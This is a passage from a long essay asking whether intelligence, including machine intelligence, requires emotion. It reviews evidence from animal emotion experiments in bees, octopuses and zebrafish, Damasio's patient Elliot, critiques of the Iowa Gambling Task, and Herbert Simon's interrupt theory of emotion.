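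Early mammals could imagine actions before taking them. A rat that stops at a fork in a maze may be picturing each path in turn. Bennett suggests that the older reward system responds to an imagined path much as it would to a real one, and that the rat sets off when one path triggers enough dopamine. Primates could also imagine states of mind, including wants they didn't have yet, which is how someone who has just eaten can shop for a week's dinners. Language came last, and Bennett thinks it depended on the ability to work out what other people don't know.

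Valence has a function throughout this history. Trial-and-error learning needs something to count as success, and a planner needs some way to tell that an imagined path is worth taking, or it would never stop imagining. This is a better argument than the fact that emotion and intelligence increased together.

Bennett compares the steps to the arrival of electricity in homes, followed by television. Any television needs electricity. Early sets also had to run on the fairly low voltage that homes happened to have, but that voltage could have been different. We can't tell from the order of events in evolution whether emotion is a requirement, like electricity, or an accident of history, like the voltage. Planning surely needs some way to rate outcomes. It is much less clear that it needs lingering moods or a chemical that spreads through the brain. These may simply be what mammals inherited.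 Engineers also don't seem to have to follow evolution's order. Bennett thinks that AI systems have counterparts to the earliest steps and to language, but skipped the mammalian and primate steps in between.

### When did emotion begin?

The physiologist Michel Cabanac thinks emotion began much later, in the early amniotes, the ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals (Cabanac, Cabanac and Parent, *The Emergence of Consciousness in Phylogeny*, 2009). Bjørn Grinde, who holds a similar view of consciousness, puts the date at about 320 million years ago.

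Some of the evidence comes from handling animals. Gentle handling raises a lizard's heart rate from about 70 to 110 beats a minute, and the lizard then seeks out warmth, a response known as emotional fever. Frogs show neither reaction, and goldfish didn't seek warmth when handled. Cabanac and colleagues add that amniotes play, learn to avoid particular tastes, and use pleasure in making decisions. They propose that consciousness optimises behaviour through pleasure and displeasure.

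Rey, Huntingford and colleagues (2015), in *Fish can show emotional fever*, challenged the evidence from fish. They kept zebrafish in a tank with six connected chambers, from about 18 °C at one end to 35 °C at the other. They held three groups of about 12 fish in a net for 15 minutes and left three other groups alone. For the next four hours, the netted fish spent more time in the warmer chambers than the others did, enough to raise their body temperature by an estimated 2 to 4 °C.

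However, a frightened fish might just be swimming away from where the net was. *No experimental evidence of stress-induced hyperthermia* describes two experiments that looked into this. The first repeated the test with eight groups of 12 fish and put eight more groups through the same treatment in a tank with no temperature differences. The second used groups of three in a simpler tank. Emotional fever did not appear in either experiment, and in the simpler tank the netted fish briefly showed a weaker preference for warm water than the others.

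A fish could have a state that changes its learning and choices without warming itself up, so fever may be the wrong thing to look for. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, describe what looks very much like a functional emotion in zebrafish that smelled an alarm substance from other zebrafish. The fish darted about, then became nearly still and started responding to weaker threats than before. They still swam less after the experimenters moved them to clean water.

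Part of the gap between Bennett and Cabanac comes from what they are dating. Bennett is interested in states that mark things as good or bad and then persist, while Cabanac is interested in pleasure that an animal consciously feels. Other signs of consciousness give other dates. Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, look for organised maps of the senses in the brain. All living vertebrates have these, so they put consciousness in the first vertebrates, more than 520 million years ago. *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* extends it to the arthropods and cephalopods of about the same period. (Insects are arthropods, and cephalopods include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.)

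The argument from history depends on when emotion began. If it began 320 million years ago, fish had already been learning from reward for some 200 million years without it, so that kind of learning didn't need emotion. Bees and octopuses would also have become clever without emotion, unless they evolved it separately. Bennett's date supports the argument better, but "emotion" then has to mean something a worm can have, which doesn't support the claim that high intelligence needs human-like emotions.

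### Pessimistic bees

The ancestors of bees and octopuses parted from ours more than 500 million years ago, so researchers have looked hard for emotion in both. The usual method is the judgement-bias test. Experimenters teach animals that one signal means something good and another means something bad, or nothing. They then do something pleasant or unpleasant to some of the animals and show them all a signal halfway between the two. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst from ambiguous signs, and the experimenters want to know whether animals do the same. *Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026) counts more than 200 such studies. According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, the only insects tested this way are honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

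Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, gave honeybees 12 training trials with two blends of the same two odours. A blend in the ratio 1 to 9 came with sugar water, and the reverse blend came with bitter quinine or weaker sugar water. The researchers then shook 78 of the bees for 60 seconds, to imitate a predator breaking into the hive, and left 69 alone. They tested all the bees on both blends and three mixtures in between. The shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts to the bad odour and to the mixture most like it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the overall pattern about once in 200 such experiments. The shaken bees responded to the good odour as readily as the others, so they hadn't simply lost their appetite or sense of smell. In a separate set of bees, shaking roughly halved the dopamine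 in their blood and cut the serotonin by about two-thirds.

The effect was largest for the bad odour itself, which the bees had already smelled in training. Bees that had only become better at telling the odours apart would behave in much the same way, so this experiment alone is not conclusive.

Later tests on bumblebees strengthen the case. Mendl describes a 2025 experiment by Romero-González and colleagues, who taught bees that flowers of one colour, blue or green, held sugar water and that flowers of the other colour held plain water. Just before the test, 24 bees got an unexpected drop of strong sugar water and another 24 got none. The bees that got the treat flew sooner to flowers of an in-between colour. Since sugar might just make a bee livelier, the researchers ran another version in a T-shaped maze with 48 bees in each group. A blue maze might mean a rich reward on the right, for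 example, and a green one a poorer reward on the left. When the colour was ambiguous, the bees that had had the treat favoured the side with the rich reward, though being livelier would give them no particular reason to choose it.

The researchers also let some bees spend 30 seconds with another bee that had just drunk sugar water. Those bees then visited the ambiguous flowers as quickly as if they had drunk the sugar water themselves, but not if the two bees had met in the dark.

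Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, found the opposite effect after an unpleasant experience. Bumblebees responded to an ambiguous colour by entering one of two chambers, and the stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often.

Some researchers doubt that these bees are in anything like a mood. Responding to an earlier bumblebee experiment in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017) pointed out that an unexpected sip of sugar may simply increase appetite. Another possible explanation is peak shift, a pattern in how animals generalise. An animal that has learned to approach one colour and ignore another often responds most strongly to a colour slightly beyond the first, on the side away from the second. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, a reward made bees respond more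 to an ambiguous stimulus but less to a new one, and it made no difference when the bees' training had eliminated peak shift. A bee that had become generally more optimistic should have responded more in all these cases.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* answers the appetite objection by saying that motivation is a mental state too, so the objection replaces one emotion-like explanation with another. This seems right for functional emotion, because such an appetite would change what a bee chooses to do about an unfamiliar flower. The peak-shift result is a bigger problem, because it suggests a narrow change in how bees respond to stimuli. None of this shows whether a bee feels anything, and Bateson and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say only that it is inconsistent to call a dog anxious because of this test but refuse to call a bee anxious for the same reason.

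### Octopuses in pain

An animal can detect damage and pull away from it without finding it unpleasant. To test for this unpleasantness, called the affective side of pain, experimenters check whether pain or relief changes the animal's later choices.

Sinmez and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers let each octopus explore a tank with two patterned chambers and noted which one it preferred. The next day they injected eight octopuses in one arm with dilute acetic acid and seven with salt water, then shut each one in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When the octopuses could choose again about five hours later, those given acid avoided that chamber, while those given salt water kept their earlier preference.

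In another test, the researchers injected each octopus with acid or salt water, shut it in its preferred chamber, then numbed the injected arm with lidocaine and moved the octopus to the other chamber. The octopuses given acid came to prefer the chamber where they had been numb. Those given salt water didn't, so lidocaine isn't rewarding in itself. This suggests that the octopuses given acid were seeking relief, but the experiment had no group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Without that group, it is hard to tell whether the octopuses were drawn to the place where the pain stopped or were just avoiding the place where it started.

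The sceptical case in *Designing Brains for Pain* draws on octopuses that have lost parts of their brains. Octopuses without the inferior frontal system still swim away from harmful things and learn from electric shocks to avoid things they see. If these behaviours involve pain, the pain must arise separately in several regions, which the paper calls unlikely. This is a reasonable argument against a single pain centre. But octopuses do a lot of their processing in their arms, outside the central brain, and a state could serve the function of pain while arising in several places at once.

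The only judgement-bias test in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, used cuttlefish. In *Stress produces negative judgement bias in cuttlefish*, Giancola-Detmering and Crook (2024) kept nine cuttlefish in bare tubs for six days and chased them with a net twice a day for the last three. Eight others stayed undisturbed in furnished tubs. The stressed cuttlefish were slower to enter a room marked with an ambiguous pattern and spent less time hunting in it. The samples were small, partly because 15 of the original 32 animals never learned the task well enough to take part, and the researchers acknowledge that wariness of a new pattern could explain some of the effect.

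Taken together, these experiments make functional emotion in insects and cephalopods fairly likely. They are much weaker evidence of feeling.

### One origin or several?

If octopuses and mammals became intelligent separately, and both did so with emotion, how much the second case adds to the evidence from the first depends on what their last common ancestor already had. Similarly, Miller (2025) notes that if birds and mammals are both sentient, then either sentience evolved at least twice or the ancestor of all amniotes had it.

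Octopus intelligence seems to have evolved independently of ours. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* places insects, octopuses and vertebrates on lines that had separated by the Cambrian explosion, about 540 to 520 million years ago. Bennett cites evidence that the common ancestor's brain had little more than a simple sensory region and a motor region. Octopuses are also molluscs, like clams, and nobody thinks clams descend from a highly intelligent ancestor. Insects are a slightly harder case, because parts of their brains resemble the vertebrate regions that handle learning and select actions. Some biologists think insects and vertebrates inherited these parts from a common ancestor. Bennett thinks they evolved separately, since nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and segmented worms all lack them.

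The ingredients of emotion seem to be much older. Neuropeptides are signalling chemicals that can change how whole neural circuits behave. Sinmez and colleagues report that at least 30 neuropeptide systems go back to the common ancestor of insects, octopuses and vertebrates. According to Bennett, that ancestor also used dopamine and had neurons that signalled whether things were good or bad.

Shared chemicals don't prove shared emotions, though. Honeybees use octopamine to learn about rewards and dopamine to learn to associate odours with bitter quinine, whereas in Bennett's account of vertebrates, dopamine is central to learning from reward. The chemicals may be ancient while their functions have changed. It is also uncertain whether simple animals have any general signal for good and bad. Researchers looked in *C. elegans* for a shared pattern of activity separating attractive from repulsive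 smells and didn't find one, although Sinmez and colleagues caution that the methods may have missed it.

All these animals most likely inherited a basic form of valence, and octopuses and mammals then separately evolved more elaborate emotions along with their intelligence. If so, the octopus is good evidence that a brain very different from a mammal's can become intelligent while using emotion. It provides little evidence about whether a brain could become intelligent without valence, because the octopus's ancestors already had valence before they became intelligent.

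The evidence from animals as a whole has a related problem. To find out whether intelligence depends on valence, we would want to compare animals with valence to animals without it, but practically every animal that moves around in search of food has valence. Even a flatworm has it, since it swims towards food and gives up sooner the brighter the light gets.

### From "only known" to "necessary"

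Every intelligent animal also has cells and a metabolism, and descends from something that lived in the sea, but few people conclude that an intelligent machine must share these traits. Evolution builds new traits from existing ones, as when the fins of fish became the legs of lizards. Once early animals had valence, their descendants would probably have kept building on it whether or not intelligence required it.

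An illustrative calculation shows how little the animal evidence can settle. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses, that emotion is necessary for high intelligence and that it is only a convenient solution for evolution. If emotion is necessary, the chance that all intelligent animals have it is 1. If it is only convenient, the chance is still high, say 0.95. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, the probability that emotion is necessary becomes

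(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.513.

So learning that every intelligent animal has emotions moves this person from 50 percent to about 51.

The 0.95 is a guess, and a defender could argue for a lower number. Using 0.5 raises the answer to 67 percent. But the defender would need a reason to think evolution could easily have produced clever animals without emotion, and even clever animals have to eat, flee and mate.

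Separate origins of emotion would strengthen the case that high intelligence requires it, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose emotion had arisen independently in five intelligent lineages, and that each had a 0.95 chance of evolving it if it were useful but not necessary. The chance of finding it in all five would then be 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which would raise the probability that emotion is necessary from 50 to 56 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 43 such lineages, and valence may have arisen only once if it goes back to a common ancestor.

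Finding a highly intelligent system with nothing that serves the function of emotion would change the odds much more, because no such system can exist if emotion is necessary. Investigators could still report one by mistake. Suppose they would report one 2 percent of the time if emotion is necessary and 50 percent of the time if it isn't. Their report would then cut the probability that emotion is necessary from 51 percent to about 4 percent.

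Machines could also provide strong evidence that emotion is necessary. Engineers might, for example, build three highly intelligent machines to unrelated designs, try to leave emotion out, and find that all three develop functional emotions anyway. If evolution used emotion only because it was convenient, each machine might have had a 0.3 chance of this, or 0.027 for all three. The probability that emotion is necessary would then rise from 51 percent to more than 97 percent. Machines trained on human writing would be weaker evidence, since they could have picked up the emotions from people.

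The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference in scale. Animals all started with much the same equipment, so even a long list of intelligent animals with emotions adds little evidence that intelligence requires emotion. A machine doesn't have to start with that equipment.

### What a builder should copy

A defender can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that the only working example of intelligence is the best guide for someone starting to build a second kind, even without proof that emotion is necessary. A cook who has one successful recipe and doesn't know why it works would be unwise to start leaving out ingredients. Bennett similarly treats the brain as a guide, saying that the newer areas of the primate neocortex contain the blueprint for AI systems that can infer what people mean.

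The comparison with cells and metabolism is also a weaker objection than it first seems. Metabolism keeps a brain running, as a power supply keeps a computer running, but it doesn't help an animal choose a path through a maze. In Bennett's sequence, valence is part of how the animal decides, which is a reason to copy valence that doesn't apply to metabolism.

This reply is a convincing reason to start by giving any machine that acts in the world a way to rate outcomes as better or worse. It is less helpful about how much else to copy from animals. A builder could keep the rating and leave out the racing heart, the lingering mood and the influence of one animal's mood on another's, and the history of animals wouldn't show whether that was a mistake.

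The reply also depends on what emotion does inside a brain, which is a separate argument from the fact that every clever animal has emotions. Researchers can't study a clever animal that evolved without emotion, but brain injuries sometimes come close to removing emotion from one that had it.

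## What do patients with damaged emotions show about reasoning?

The best-known evidence that human reasoning needs emotion comes from a patient known as Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. A benign tumour the size of a small orange had grown above Elliot's nasal cavities and pressed on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it along with the brain tissue it had damaged. Elliot lost tissue mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, and more on the right side than the left.

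After the operation, Elliot could still read a client's documents, understand them and see how to sort them. But he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. Or he might stop sorting and spend the day reading just one. He lost his job and then others. Friends warned him about a disreputable business partner, but he invested all his savings with the man and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again.

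Elliot did well on Damasio's tests, which explains why an earlier clinic had found no sign of brain disease and recommended psychotherapy. His IQ was in the superior range. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Most patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but Elliot had no trouble switching. He did better than healthy people at considering the consequences of breaking social conventions, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. At the end of one session, he listed plenty of sensible ways to handle imaginary social problems, then added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

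Damasio had concentrated on Elliot's intellect and only later noticed how calmly Elliot told his story. The story seemed to upset Damasio more than it upset Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said subjects that had once stirred him no longer did. By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them had flat emotions and made poor decisions.

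Damasio concluded that Elliot's loss of emotion probably contributed to his bad decisions, since his reasoning seemed intact. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has used a similar case to ask what machine learning might be missing.

### Gut feelings as a filter

Damasio imagines a business owner who could win a valuable client, but the client is the archenemy of the owner's best friend. To decide by calculation alone, the owner would have to estimate what the deal and the friendship are worth, predict how each would change over the years, and compare them on a common scale. Damasio thinks anyone who relied on this method would take far too long or lose track of the intermediate results.

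His alternative is the somatic marker hypothesis ("soma" is Greek for body). It describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person chooses something, it turns out badly, and their body reacts unpleasantly.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that kind of choice to that bodily state.
3. When the person later considers a similar choice, the link brings back some of the unpleasant state, before they have weighed the costs and benefits.
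4. The gut feeling draws their attention to the danger. They may drop the option at once, and then reason about the options that remain.

Good outcomes create positive markers in the same way, and Damasio thinks these markers let people put up with surgery or graduate school. A marker can also influence a choice without the person noticing it.

Discarding options early saves a lot of work. If a plan has four stages with ten options at each, there are 10,000 possible plans. If gut feelings eliminate seven of the ten options at every stage, only 3⁴ = 81 plans remain. But any quick way of discarding bad options would save just as much work, whether or not it involved the body.

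Damasio thinks the brain can sometimes bypass the body through an "as if" loop, in which the brain regions that map the body behave as though it had changed. The bodily route is the most disputed part of his hypothesis. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, calls it a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotional feelings come from sensing changes in the body. The route seems strangely indirect, because the brain has to evaluate an option before it can produce the appropriate bodily response, and then has to sense that response to learn the result of its own evaluation. If the "as if" loop is enough, a machine could have markers without a heart or a stomach, much as Yudkowsky's robot arm works without blood.

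### Four decks of cards

Elliot did well on laboratory tests, so Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed one that was more like real life. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the test, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

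Two of the decks look attractive but lose money in the long run. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the order of the cards, which makes it easy to calculate how much a player has won or lost at each point.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total after 8 cards | Total after 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
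| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

Deck B looks good at first because each of its first eight cards wins $100 with no penalty. The ninth also wins $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, which leaves the player $350 behind on that deck. Over ten cards, A and B each pay $1,000 and charge $1,250 in penalties, while C and D each pay $500 and charge $250. The player therefore loses an average of $25 per card from A or B and gains an average of $25 per card from C or D.

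Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, Elliot (identified as E.V.R.), six patients with similar damage, and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The nine comparison patients played as well as the healthy players, though several had memory problems. Elliot and the six similar patients chose mostly from A and B. A difference that large from the healthy players would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. Elliot played three more times over the following months and never improved, whereas healthy players improved when they played again.

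According to Damasio, Elliot wanted to win and could say at the end which decks were bad. After a large penalty from one deck, he and the other patients avoided it for a few turns, as healthy players do, but then went back to it. Bechara and colleagues concluded that these patients act on immediate prospects, almost regardless of future consequences.

The result is somewhat weaker because the researchers selected patients who had ventromedial damage and were also known to make bad decisions. The experiment therefore shows that the game detects bad decision-making, but not how often such damage causes it.

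### Sweat and knowledge

Sweating changes how well the skin conducts electricity, so electrodes can pick up reactions too slight for a person to notice. In an experiment that Damasio describes, people looked at hundreds of slides, most of them bland and a few disturbing. Healthy people's skin reacted to the disturbing slides, but the skin of the patients with frontal damage did not, although it responded normally to a sudden noise or a deep breath. These patients could still describe the pictures and explain why they were horrible.

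*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports the same kind of measurement, taken from seven patients and 12 healthy players during the card game. Both groups reacted after winning or losing. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to react before choosing a card, particularly from a bad deck, but the patients never did.

The title of the next experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), gives its main conclusion. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew. According to India Environment Portal's *The best guide*, all ten healthy players had a hunch about the bad decks by about card 50, and seven consciously knew how to win by card 80. The other three never worked it out but still chose well. The healthy players had apparently started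 to sweat when considering the bad decks, and to avoid them, before they knew why. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they volunteered. The experimenters had only asked them to tell everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave things out when they answer such broad questions. Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. It asked them to rate each deck and to estimate its usual win, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and the average penalty. These estimates give an expected result per card:

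win − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty.

For deck A, the correct answer is 100 − (5 ÷ 10) × 250 = −25.

At every check, beginning at card 20, most of the students who filled in the questionnaire could identify one of the two best decks, judged by the cards they had seen. Nearly everyone who chose well at a given point could give a reason that justified the choice. The students knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland also point out that in the 1997 experiment, the players' preference for the good decks before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

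This removes the main reason for thinking that players sweated before they consciously knew anything about the decks, because the sweating could be a reaction to what they already knew. Maia and McClelland say that it doesn't show that conscious knowledge caused the good choices.

Alternatively, the players may have been reacting to risk. The bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the larger swings, and players sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio's group replied that this sweating might reflect a positive marker. But if people sweat before both good and bad choices, they would need some other signal to tell the two apart.

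The effect is also small. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies with a total of 1,364 healthy players. In the 15 studies that allowed the comparison, people who sweated more before choosing tended to play better. The correlation was 0.22, so sweating accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. In the eight studies that compared sweating before good and bad decks, the correlation was 0.10, or about 1 percent of the variation. Simonovic and colleagues still count this as support for Damasio, but they warn that researchers probably published positive results more often than negative ones.

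Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis holds that emotional signals help people act well whether or not they know the facts. It therefore predicts patients like those who knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway. This is a fair reading of the hypothesis, but it makes the case depend almost entirely on the patients, because a healthy player who knows which decks are bad and sweats could be guided by either the knowledge or the emotional signal.

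### Unlearning a good first impression

Another possible explanation for the patients' bad choices is that people with ventromedial damage can learn what is good but have trouble unlearning it. Decks A and B start well, so a good player has to learn to like them and then change their mind.

Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Rolls and colleagues on patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. The patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen to gain points and to leave another alone. The experimenters then swapped the patterns' roles. The patients could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the old pattern.

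Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this explanation by changing only the order of the cards in the game, so that A and B no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

This result is probably the most damaging to the original interpretation, because changing the order of the cards shouldn't have helped patients who had no way to mark a deck as bad. It also counts against the idea that the patients ignore future consequences. As Maia and McClelland observe, each penalty in this game comes with the card that causes it, so even a player who thought only about the next card would do better with C and D.

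Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that stopping a habit takes a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They pointed out that many of these patients do well on the Wisconsin test, which requires switching from one rule to another. Elliot was one of them, so a general difficulty with changing course can't be the whole explanation. But the "stop" signal is much more limited than the gut feelings in the original hypothesis, and unless someone can measure it separately, calling it emotional doesn't explain much.

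### Did the damage spare everything else?

The argument from Elliot assumes that he lost emotion and nothing else that matters to decisions, but there are several reasons to doubt this. The tests he took missed a problem that had led him to lose his jobs, his savings and two marriages, so they could also have missed a problem with reasoning. Damasio notes that in most of the tests of social understanding, Elliot only had to think of options or predict outcomes. He didn't have to choose an option, deal with the other person's response and then choose again.

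Damasio also considered a subtle defect in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Elliot might have been able to imagine the future but not to keep it in mind long enough to affect his choice. Someone who starts sorting documents and then spends the day reading one of them could easily have this problem. Bechara and colleagues' early measurements fit better with missing markers, either alone or combined with a memory problem.

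The card game can't settle this, because a poor score is not a reliable sign of missing emotion. Playing well also takes working memory, for which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, is important. In 1994 the comparison patients, some of whom had damage there, played normally. But later work, including *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002), found that patients with dorsolateral damage can do badly too, and by 2005 Bechara and colleagues agreed. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 review, points out that healthy people also vary a good deal in how they play.

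Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, describes the region as representing the value of things and says that damage to it disrupts learning about value. If so, Elliot's main loss may have been the ability to update his sense of what things were worth and be guided by it. This would still support the claim that intelligence needs the work that emotions do, because assigning value is a large part of that work. It gives much less support to the claim that intelligence needs feeling, since his flat feelings could be another effect of the same damage rather than the cause of his bad decisions.

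Elliot had not lost all emotion, either. He was quietly funny, occasionally flared up in anger, and wanted to win the card game. A New York stockbroker, whose case doctors described in 1932, lost even more of his frontal lobes to a tumour. He could still calculate and play checkers well, but he never carried out even his simplest plans for returning to work. His emotional life seemed shallow, yet he boasted constantly and could be cruel to his wife. Neither case shows what a person without any emotions could do.

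### Calm on an icy road

A patient with ventromedial damage once drove to Damasio's laboratory through freezing rain. The woman driving ahead of him skidded on a patch of ice, panicked, braked and went into a ditch. He then drove calmly over the same patch, following the correct procedure for ice, and later described the scene without any sign of distress. Damasio thinks the patient's lack of normal gut reactions was a great advantage here, because most people would have had to fight the urge to brake.

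The next day, Damasio offered the same patient two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. The patient took out his diary and spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other appointments and the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left.

Damasio sees this as showing the limits of pure reason, because a healthy person would have felt how silly the exercise was. But the patient was also reasoning badly. If the better date could save him ten minutes at most, it made no sense to spend half an hour choosing it. A scheduling program could avoid this mistake with a rule to stop comparing options once further comparison would take more time than it could save. The patient needed something to stop him, as a feeling of impatience or embarrassment probably does in healthy people.

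Bechara and colleagues accepted in 2005 that patients like this one make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks. Emotions can also impair healthy people's decisions. In *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*, a 2024 study, disgust unrelated to the card game made people's choices worse. Damasio gives the example of people who fear flying more than driving, although driving is far more dangerous. He also cites measurements of the conductor Herbert von Karajan, who flew his own jet. When someone told him to make an emergency take-off just after landing, his pulse rose much less than it did when he conducted Beethoven.

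### Losing a part and never having it

Elliot's troubles show that an adult human brain depends on the ventromedial cortex, but another kind of mind might be organised differently from the start. His brain had developed with this region in place, and he had spent decades learning to make decisions with its help. Losing it may have been like losing power steering. A car whose power steering fails can be harder to steer than one designed without it, because the rest of its steering was designed to work with assistance.

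People who lose the region in infancy are a better test, because they have a whole childhood to develop some other way of deciding. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults in whom the region was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but their social behaviour was severely impaired, they were insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, and their bodies didn't respond normally to the prospect of punishment. Damasio describes similar cases in which the patient's social sense never matured.

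Even a young brain doesn't seem to find a good substitute for the damaged region, although two people are a very small sample. The trouble therefore doesn't seem to be only that adults can't adjust to losing something they have always relied on, and the region looks more important to human intelligence than it does from Elliot's case alone. But an infant's genes still build the rest of the brain to work with the missing part. A machine's designers can arrange the whole system differently, and training can adjust every part of it to work without emotion.

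For the card game, the substitute can be very simple. Suppose a program turns over ten cards from each deck, records the average result, and then plays only the decks with the best averages. Its first 40 cards lose $500 on A and B and gain $500 on C and D, so it breaks even. Its other 60 cards come from C and D and gain about $25 each, so it finishes roughly $1,500 ahead. Elliot knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, which the program can't do because its programmer made the averages determine its choice.

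The averages serve some of the functions of somatic markers, since they come from past outcomes, mark each deck as good or bad, and determine what the program does next. The program has nothing resembling dread of deck B, and adding it would not improve its play. But as with the chess programs, a person has already chosen the goal and narrowed the options, whereas Elliot had to work out for himself at the office which of many possible things deserved his attention.

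## Does any intelligent system need emotions to choose its goals and direct its attention?

One argument that machines need emotions starts from the situation any intelligent agent is in, so it doesn't rely on how brains evolved or on what brain damage does to people. Such an agent has several things to do, can't do them all at once, and doesn't know what will happen next. If only emotion can deal with that situation, a machine needs emotion too, however its designers build it.

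Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early and influential account of this kind. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained in 1963 that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and pursued a single goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) tried to show how a theory that treats the mind as a kind of program could include both emotions and many goals. He was explaining human behaviour and expressly set aside what computers could do, but much of his reasoning would also apply to a machine with many goals.

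### Simon's interrupt system

Simon assumed that the brain does roughly one demanding thing at a time, working with only about seven familiar items in any tenth of a second. A mind like this can do a lot without emotion. It can handle its goals in a queue, as long as they take up only a small part of its time and each one joins the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough to leave time to find food before starvation. A single goal can also include many conditions. Simon's example is a hungry gentleman whose goal is to eat legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket.

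A mind can use simple rules to decide when to stop working on a goal. It can stop when a result is good enough, when it has used up a set amount of time, or when every method it knows has failed. Simon called the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement", but a programmer could write either in a line or two of code.

The queue doesn't work when something can't wait. Simon argued that an agent with urgent needs must have an interrupt system. Some process has to check for those needs, continuously or very frequently, while the agent works on something else, and it must be able to make the agent stop. The agent may then abandon the old task or return to it later.

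Simon thought that interruptions in people come from sudden events such as a loud noise, from bodily needs that pass a threshold, and from memories, as when someone in a meeting remembers leaving the stove on. An interruption replaces the person's current goals, often makes their heart race, and produces a feeling. Simon was concerned almost entirely with the change of goals. He thought the bodily arousal was a result of this change in the brain, because animals still behave emotionally after losing most of the connections between the brain and the nerves that control arousal. So his theory does not require the bodily route that Damasio later proposed.

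The theory explains a good deal about when people get emotional. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. With practice, they learn to talk and balance together, so they are interrupted less and feel less emotion. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them better. Other people are usually the least predictable part of a person's surroundings, which would explain why social life is so emotional.

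Simon's case for interruption is very strong, because any agent with limited capacity and deadlines it can't foresee needs some way to drop what it is doing. A computer that runs many processes at once needs to drop fewer of them, but even a very fast robot can't drive to two places at once, so it must sometimes leave one task for a more urgent one.

Whether the interrupt system deserves the name "emotion" is less clear. Simon said that some programs already had simple interrupt systems. EPAM, a model of how people memorise nonsense syllables, would stop learning one syllable when the next appeared, and few people would call that an emotional reaction. He also admitted that his theory probably didn't cover the intense emotion people can feel while listening to music, which needn't interrupt anything. So interruption and emotion each seem able to occur without the other.

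### Knowing what to ignore

A process that monitors for important events has to distinguish them from unimportant ones. This is hard, and philosophers discuss it as the frame problem.

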